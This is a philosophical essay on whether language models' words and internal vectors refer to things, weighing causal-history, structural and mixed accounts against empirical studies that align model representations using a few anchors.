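Ostertag's second argument applies even to people who reject the intention requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen say that our word "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the water-like substance on Twin Earth, because H₂O is in the word's history. Ostertag replies that oxygen is also in that history, since every sample of H₂O contains it. So the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen.

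The argument uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's theory of explanation. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, John's untreated syphilis explains the difference provided the other two never had it. If all three had it, it wouldn't explain why only John developed paresis. Similarly, H₂O's place in the history of "water" explains why the word doesn't refer to XYZ, which was never on Earth, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen.

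Ostertag considers four ways to repair the explanation:

| Proposed difference between H₂O and oxygen | Why it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of "water" trace back to H₂O. | They trace back to oxygen too, including at any original baptism. |
| Chemists, to whom others defer, use "water" in the presence of H₂O. | Oxygen is present on all the same occasions. |
| Chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O. | Chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. |
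| Chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O when they are talking as scientists. | Ordinary speakers would have to defer to just those uses, and chemists vary even there. |

An example from the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg shows one reason the last repair fails. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction will accept any ordinary mixture of isotopes, but in experiments where the isotopes matter, the same request means something narrower. Ostertag also doubts that a history without beliefs or intentions could explain how everyone else defers to the right uses.

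One could answer that nothing in the model has to determine whether "water" refers to H₂O or to oxygen. If people's word "water" already refers to H₂O, a model that inherits the word also inherits its reference. We would still have to explain how the people who first used the word fixed its reference, but they did have beliefs and intentions. This answer helps only if training continues their practice, as Koch argues it does.

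The other possibility is that structure determines which candidate the word refers to. People write that they drink water, that it freezes and that rivers are full of it. They write that oxygen is a gas that they breathe and that makes up about a fifth of the air. The place of "water" in this network of descriptions fits H₂O far better than oxygen. As in the answer to Newman, history would limit the candidates to things that helped produce the word, and structure would then determine which of them it refers to. Søgaard defends a similar mixed view, on which both a model's internal structure and its links to human speakers can give its words reference.

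But a word can't simply refer to whichever candidate best fits the structure. Schmidt is also part of the history of "Gödel", because his proof made the name famous, and most of what people say with the name fits him better. A more careful division would have structure determine what *sort* of thing a word stands for, such as a liquid, a person or a city, and history determine which one. "Water" then refers to the liquid rather than to an element in it, and "Gödel" still refers to Gödel.

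This proposal doesn't settle how many isotopes "water" allows, but Weisberg's example suggests that the question has no single answer. A harder problem is that the words for sorts, such as "liquid" and "city", need reference too. People can learn these words partly by seeing and touching liquids and cities, but a model trained only on text has to learn them from other words.

### Badly trained models

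The chain also seems to give good and bad models the same reference. Søgaard imagines two models trained on exactly the same text but from different random starting points. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but the first has learned to associate slamming with doors, and the second only Benny with doors. If this was the only sentence about slamming doors in their training text, the first model has no better link to human writers than the second, although it seems to understand the sentence better. In a more extreme case, a model might have learned nothing except that a capital letter often follows a full stop.

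Søgaard's objection is about understanding, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words might refer. People can refer with words they barely understand, as they do with "elm" and "beech". So the model that associates Benny with doors could still produce a word that refers to doors.

That reply doesn't cover the model that has learned only about capital letters. If it produces "Oslo" at random, its history still includes people who wrote about Oslo, but it isn't continuing their use of the name. Koch can exclude it because he requires training to secure continuity, which it hasn't done here. Mandelkern and Linzen could exclude it by requiring a speaker to draw some of the usual inferences. Both answers make reference depend on what the model has learned as well as where it learned it. Both also leave unclear how much it must learn, though that is equally unclear for a child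 just starting to speak.

### Names that are not in the training text

A model can also produce a name it didn't inherit. Suppose a user gives a chatbot some anonymous letters, and it suggests calling the writer "Marlow". Nobody has used "Marlow" for this person before, so no earlier use could have passed on the reference.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this difficulty in 2024 and call it the novel reference problem. They discuss the idea that a language model is more like a library than a librarian, because it passes on what people have written without having beliefs or intentions of its own. As Søgaard reports, they defend this idea for ordinary new sentences. A model copies words from its training text and assembles them in ways sensitive to whether the result is intelligible, so the new sentence can have a meaning derived from the old ones, but a newly coined name has no earlier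 uses from which to derive a meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's ordinary sentences have even derived meaning. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the copier hardly altered it. A language model isn't a copier, and they argue that it isn't sensitive to meaning either. If speakers of English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings, had written the same training text, the model would have learned exactly the same weights.

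This thought experiment shows less than it seems to. A photocopier would also make identical copies of *Silent Spring* if the book were in English*, but each copy would have the meaning of its own original. So a process can preserve meaning without being sensitive to it. The important difference between a copier and a model is that only the copier keeps the words in their original order.

Coined names are harder to explain. Koch thinks it plausible that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, and that people could then pick the name up. The description "the author of these letters" can fix what the name refers to, just as Le Verrier's description did for Neptune. But Koch's argument about design can't explain how the *model* introduces the name, because there is no earlier use of it for training to continue. Naming something also seems to require more than a sentence with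 the right meaning, since an actor who says "I name this ship" on a stage hasn't named a ship.

The user might do the naming by accepting the model's suggestion. This explanation works if the user replies, "Good, what else do we know about Marlow?" It works less well if the model writes ten pages about Marlow before anyone reads any of them, since those pages already seem to be about the author of the letters.

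Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has these attitudes if attributing them explains its behaviour well, even if it isn't conscious. On this view, if models successfully coin names, that is some evidence that they can meet Kripke's requirement in the ordinary way. People who think intentions require consciousness will reject this explanation, and will have to either credit the naming to someone else or deny that "Marlow" referred to anyone until a person adopted it.

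### Names that shift and names that many people share

Even when people intend to preserve a name's reference, it can change. Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood reports about it and used the name for the island. He meant to follow the existing use, so on a simple reading of Kripke's picture the name should still refer to the mainland, but it refers to the island.

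Evans's theory of dominant sources explains the shift, and it gives the right answer for a model without requiring the model to intend anything. A model trained on modern text gets nearly all its information about "Madagascar" from descriptions of the island.

A name's source is harder to assign when many people share the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. The name may have no dominant source in the training text, or its dominant source may be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

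That result would be absurd, but a model also gets names from outside its training text. Wheeler describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. In each message, "Samuel" refers to the one who filled in the form from which the bank's program took the name. A model can take "Muhammad" from a customer's record in the same way. If a user writes that an aardvark called Napoleon has stopped eating, the chatbot's next "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark. Koch allows for this kind of borrowing, but notes that the reference stays within that chat, because most systems don't add users' messages to their training data.

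Green considers a model whose training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If a sentence with the name mentions the four causes, it refers to the philosopher, and if it mentions Jackie Onassis, it probably refers to the magnate. If the sentence fits both men equally well, there may be no fact about which one it refers to. Green doesn't think this problem is special to models, since people are sometimes ambiguous without noticing.

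A conflict between a model's context and its internal state would more closely parallel Sita's case. Suppose the surrounding text suggests baseball, but the vector that led the model to write "bat" belongs to the cluster for mammals. Mandelkern and Linzen mention both context and vectors as ways to identify a word's sense without appealing to intentions, but they don't say which should take precedence. If we go by the vector, as we went by Sita's belief, then the model's internal states help determine what its words refer to, assuming the vector is itself about mammals.

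### From the word to the vector

The history of the word "Paris" might determine what it refers to in a model's output without determining what any vector represents. When a printer prints "Paris", the word refers to the city, but no electrical signal in the printer represents the city. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's vector grounding problem also concerns the model's internal states. They distinguish five often confused notions of grounding and argue that only referential grounding matters for this problem.

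Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, doubt that an account of reference should start from the history of words. As internalists, they explain meaning by what happens in speakers' minds. They accept that a causal history may suit names such as "Peano", but ask what things in the world "love" or "democracy" could trace back to. "Here" and "us" need a speaker with a location and companions, and it isn't clear what they would refer to in a model's output. The tokens a model processes often aren't words. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of use as a word.

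Baggio and Murphy also argue that words connect with our mental models of the world, not directly with the world. Suppose John and James are hunting each other. We could say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. They think a single event couldn't have all these properties, so the sentences must depend on how people think about the event. An externalist could reply that there were two chases.

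Baggio and Murphy hold that only people refer, not words. A text from Luke and an identical trail left by ants give a reader the same marks, and the difference lies in what happens in the reader's mind. Language models lack the mental systems that connect words with the world, so neither the models nor their words can refer. But Baggio and Murphy also want people to be able to call a model's biography of Peano false when it is false, so they propose that the text can be *about* Peano without referring to him, as a summary of physics papers can be about electrons.

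The proposal still has to explain what makes the text about Peano. One of Baggio and Murphy's examples suggests that history is part of the explanation. They imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and think it obvious that its output would have no philosophical importance, however fluent and accurate. An externalist can explain this by the fact that nobody ever used those marks to talk about anything. A reader who didn't know how the model was trained would react to its output exactly as to any other model's, so the reader's mind can't explain the difference.

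Their doubt has more force against internal states. The history of a word belongs to a community, and it can tell a reader how to take a sentence without anything in the model connecting that sentence with the world. At least three things might give a vector content as well:

- **Its cause.** Cappelen and Dever's proposal about dominant sources could apply to a vector if most of the information that shaped it came from Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that causes are everywhere and not every effect represents its cause. A dent in a car doesn't represent the lamp post.
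- **Its function.** Training might have selected the vector for carrying information about the city. This would explain what the dent lacks, but the content would then come from selection, with the chain of writers only supplying the information.
- **Its role in using the word.** Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a person who reads about Peano for the first time acquires a concept of Peano, which then explains how she uses the name. A vector that helps a model interpret and produce "Paris" might similarly take on the word's reference.

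The last of these is closest to the causal view, and it is the most natural way for reference to pass from words to vectors. But a state could have such a role and still represent only the word. Researchers could test for this by checking when the state occurs. If it also occurs when a text mentions "the French capital" or the city's Roman name, Lutetia, but not when a text mentions Paris in Texas, it tracks one city under different names and distinguishes it from another with the same name. That would be evidence that the state doesn't represent just a word, though it could still represent what people believe about the city. No such test would apply to a direction that tracks latitude, because there is no word whose reference it could inherit.

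## Whether a few fixed links can anchor the whole structure

Perhaps the causal chain that runs through people's use of words fixes what a few of a model's states are about, and the relations among states fix what the rest are about, including states that have no word of their own. For example, people have used the names "Oslo" and "Rome" for centuries, and a model's vectors for such names line up along a direction that tracks latitude. No writer ever named that direction, but its relation to the vectors for the cities could make it about latitude.

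### Two sources of reference

In Søgaard's mixed view, colour words get their reference more naturally through structure, and proper names through chains. Søgaard doesn't rely on chains alone, partly because training starts from random numbers. Nothing outside the model determines those numbers, yet they affect its final state, so outside factors can't fully explain what it has learned. Søgaard admits that models with different starting numbers often end up with similar structures, so the difference may be harmless. An externalist could also reply that history only has to determine what a word refers to, not everything inside the speaker.

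The mixed view resembles the two-factor theories of meaning that philosophers such as Hartry Field and Ned Block developed in the 1970s and 1980s. On these theories, a word's meaning consists of its conceptual role, which is inside the head, and its reference, which depends on the world. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth share the conceptual role of "water" but not its reference. Gilbert Harman preferred a single factor. He counted a concept's relations to external objects as part of its conceptual role, as Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) explain in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*.

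Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what ties the two factors, role and reference, to each other. If they are independent, a sentence could have the role of "four is a prime number" but be true if and only if water is wet. Anchoring suggests an answer, because a state without its own link to the world would get its referent from its relations to states that have such a link. This would limit how independently its role and reference could vary.

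Søgaard's division between colours and names seems too sharp, though. An even wheel of twelve hues can be mapped onto itself in 24 ways. Fixing red leaves two of these, and fixing yellow as well leaves one. Real colours have a less regular structure, but an anchor or two would still help fix the mapping, and the histories of words such as "turquoise" could provide them.

### Three places on a map

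Suppose we know the distances between the places on a flat map, but not where any of them is. If we fix one place, A, then a place P that is 500 kilometres from it could be anywhere on a circle. Now fix B, 600 kilometres east of A, and let P be 500 kilometres from B too. With A at (0, 0), B at (600, 0) and P at (x, y),

x² + y² = 500²

(x − 600)² + y² = 500².

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = 300, so y is either 400 or −400, which puts P 400 kilometres north or south of the line through A and B. Every other place off the line also has two possible positions, so two anchors leave a choice between the whole map and its mirror image.

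The distance from P to a third anchor, C, shows which of the two positions is correct, as long as C isn't on the line through A and B. If C is 800 kilometres north of A, it is 500 kilometres from the northern position of P and about 1,240 from the southern one. Three anchors that aren't in a line are therefore enough to locate any place whose distances from them we know.

Inexact distances weaken this result, especially when the anchors are badly placed. If C were only 10 kilometres north of the midpoint between A and B, it would be 390 kilometres from one possible position of P and 410 from the other. An error of just over 10 kilometres could put P on the wrong side of the line. With C in its original place, even an error of 300 kilometres would leave P on the correct side.

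A space of d dimensions generally requires d + 1 anchors, so four would be enough for colours in three dimensions, but a thousand dimensions could require 1,001. The number falls if the relevant relations occupy only a few of those dimensions, or if we already have a list of the possible referents. In the earlier example with invented distances between Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis, the best-fitting of the 24 labellings reversed the cities. If we fix only Oslo, six labellings remain, and the correct one fits best, with a rank correlation of 0.77 against 0.49 for the runner-up. The correct labelling also fits best if we fix any one of the other three cities instead.

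All of this assumes that we know which relation in the world the model's distances correspond to. If chains fix what the vectors for Oslo, Berlin and Rome refer to, but nothing fixes the relation, we can still pair the vector for Tunis with a lime. We only have to define a "distance" that matches kilometres among the three anchored cities and puts the lime where the model puts Tunis. So Newman's objection still applies to everything that isn't anchored. Anchors help to place other items only if something else, such as the naturalness of distance or the way the model uses its vectors, rules out relations like this one.

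### How far known pairs go

Goldstone and Rogosky studied the combination of anchors and structure in simulations. They scattered points at random on a plane to stand for one person's concepts, then copied the points with small random shifts to stand for another person's. Their program, ABSURDIST, received only the distances within each set and had to work out which points corresponded. It keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pair, and adjusts the score repeatedly according to

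αE + βR − χI,

where E is outside evidence that the two concepts match, R is how well their distances to other concepts agree, and I is the competition from rival pairings. R gives more weight to concepts that already seem to be matched, so one good match helps to produce others.

With α set to 0, the program used only structure to match concepts. With 15 concepts in each set and one level of noise, it got 31 per cent of the matches right. Goldstone and Rogosky then started one correct pair at a score of 1 instead of about 0.5. If this had helped only that pair, accuracy could have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1)/15, or 35.6 per cent. It rose by far more, and the extra benefit was generally greater for larger sets. This supports the central idea of the mixed view. However, both sets of points were copies of one original, and the program matches one person's concepts with another's without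 connecting either to the world.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked how far structure alone could align two conceptual systems, without any anchor. They compared word vectors with vectors based on which labelled objects appear together in photographs. With 10 concepts, the fit of a pairing between the two systems correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.16), but with 300 concepts the correlation was 0.98. Even so, swapping two items of the same kind, such as a pear and an apple, reduced the fit by only 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for items of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin. Anchors should therefore matter most for distinctions within a kind, like the one between elms and beeches.

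Experiments that connect language models with vision models give a rough idea of how many anchors are enough. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) left both models unchanged and trained only a linear map from a vision model's vectors to the input of GPT-J, a language model trained on text. They showed the combined system pictures of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether its captions named the right one. The captions were right for 59 per cent of pictures when the vision model had learned from captions, 43 per cent when it had learned from category labels, 13 per cent when it had learned from pictures alone, and 0.4 per cent when it was untrained. The wrong answers were usually similar animals, so the map carried over the general kind of animal much better than the exact one. But the map was trained on about three million captioned pictures,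 far more than a few anchors.

Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *SOTAlign*, fitted simple linear maps to far fewer pairs, 10,000 captioned pictures. These maps put the right caption or picture first in 21 to 24 per cent of tests. Adding a million unpaired pictures and a million unpaired texts raised this to about 30 per cent. With only 100 pairs, both their method and the standard one failed, perhaps because the vectors have so many dimensions. Across different pairs of models, success correlated at 0.95 with how many nearest neighbours the two models shared before any fitting, so anchors work better when the structures already match well.

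Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved the structure rather than adding anchors. They pooled the vectors of several vision models and several language models, then ran GeoWarP's matching procedure once on the two pools. When they matched 21 pairs of models separately, five times each, 68 of the 105 attempts failed, but none failed with pooling. For one pair of models, the pooled method with no known matches did as well as an ordinary fit with 200 to 500 correct matches, and adding known matches improved it further.

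Pooling didn't help match radiology images or molecules to their descriptions. Results stayed near chance, although maps fitted to known pairs did much better. The matching procedure gave its own wrong answers a better score than it gave those maps. As with the four cities, the best structural match was wrong, so searching longer for a good fit wouldn't have corrected it.

### Pointing a model north

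The experiment closest to the mixed view anchors words. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models grids of 0s containing a single 1, with a word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast". After seeing examples of directions such as north and east, a model had to label grids for directions it hadn't been shown, such as south and west. For colours, each example paired a name with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt contained 63 of these pairs, covering the six primary and secondary colours and 57 colours from one region of the colour space. The test colours came from elsewhere in that space.

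A model might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web. In the rotated worlds, Patel and Pavlick therefore turned the whole arrangement, so that "north" might label what is really east, and "south" what is really west. All the relations among the words survive this. In the scrambled worlds they assigned the names at random, which destroys the relations. These are the percentages of first answers that GPT-3 got right:

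| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Guessing among such words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right, up and so on | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much worse in the scrambled one. The much smaller GPT-2 models did little better than chance with directions. GPT-3's pattern of results matters more than the low scores, because later language models are far more capable.

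*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain this, and that the model had probably learned the structure of colour space. But a model could also score some points on colours by naming the nearest example, because Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name as correct, so "blue" counted for "navy blue", and blue was always among the examples. This strategy would still work when the colours were rotated, but not when they were scrambled. Exact scoring gave lower figures with the same pattern. The compass results are better evidence, since the names the model had to produce weren't in the examples.

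They also fit the geometry, because the centre of the grid, north and east are three points that aren't in a line. With only the centre and north, a model could infer south as the opposite of north, but it couldn't tell east from west, since they would be mirror images.

### Discovering content or assigning it

The experimenters chose the anchors in all these studies, so they may have supplied the content. The rotated worlds seem to support this suspicion. GPT-3 followed the examples wherever they pointed, as if it had the relations among the directions but no orientation of its own. If its "north" had already been tied to north, examples that pointed east might have confused it.

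But people accept such stipulations too. Someone who learns that north is on the right of a building plan can find south on it, and their word "north" referred to north all along. A clear advantage in the true world would not have shown that the model had its own anchors either, because memorised tables would produce the same advantage. The rotation is a good test of whether a model has the structure, but it can't show whether the structure was already connected to the world. The grids are also text, so the examples tied "north" to the position of a character rather than to a direction on the Earth.

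Deciphering an unknown script raises the same question. A few known names can help a scholar read the rest and discover the meaning its writers gave it. If ants had left an identical pattern, the same names would yield the same reading, but the scholar would be assigning the meaning. A successful reading therefore doesn't show whether the meaning was discovered or assigned. A model's vectors derive from text that people wrote, which favours discovery, but that support comes from the vectors' causal history and not from the experiments.

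The two kinds of anchor also work differently. The model or the fitting procedure can use an experimenter's examples as data, but the model has no access to a word's history, so that history can't help it locate anything. At most, the history makes it true that a certain state is about Oslo. The experiments show that a few links can carry information across a structure, but they leave open the philosophical question of whether reference spreads in the same way.

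### From anchored words to anchored vectors

A chain anchors the word "Oslo", but the distances in question are between vectors. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) points out that Patel and Pavlick passed their input through an entire language model, while its own method maps one set of vectors directly onto another. The compass experiment therefore can't show which of GPT-3's internal states carried the relations. Merullo and colleagues did connect pictures directly to GPT-J's input vectors, but that link is part of the system they built and wasn't in GPT-J before.

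In an ordinary text-trained model, a vector could serve as an anchor only if it referred to the same thing as its word, which it might do by helping the model use that word. A model has many vectors for Oslo, one at each layer in each passage that mentions the city. The anchors would have to come from the same layer, since the distance between an early-layer vector and a late-layer one may not be meaningful.

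Suppose this works, and the vectors for Oslo, Berlin and Rome are about those cities. If they lie in that order along some direction, the direction might stand for latitude or for the coldness of winters, because both put the three cities in the same order. Chicago can help tell the two apart, since it shares Rome's latitude but has much colder winters. The direction stands for latitude if Chicago's vector lies level with Rome's along it, and for cold if Chicago's lies near Oslo's. Extra anchors can therefore help identify the relation as well as the things related, as long as the candidates are ordinary relations like latitude and cold.

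Researchers could narrow the choice further by shifting a city's vector along the direction and seeing which of the model's answers change. If the model then gave the city longer days in June but the same temperatures in January, that would be a reason to read the direction as latitude, even though human describers never supplied a word for it.
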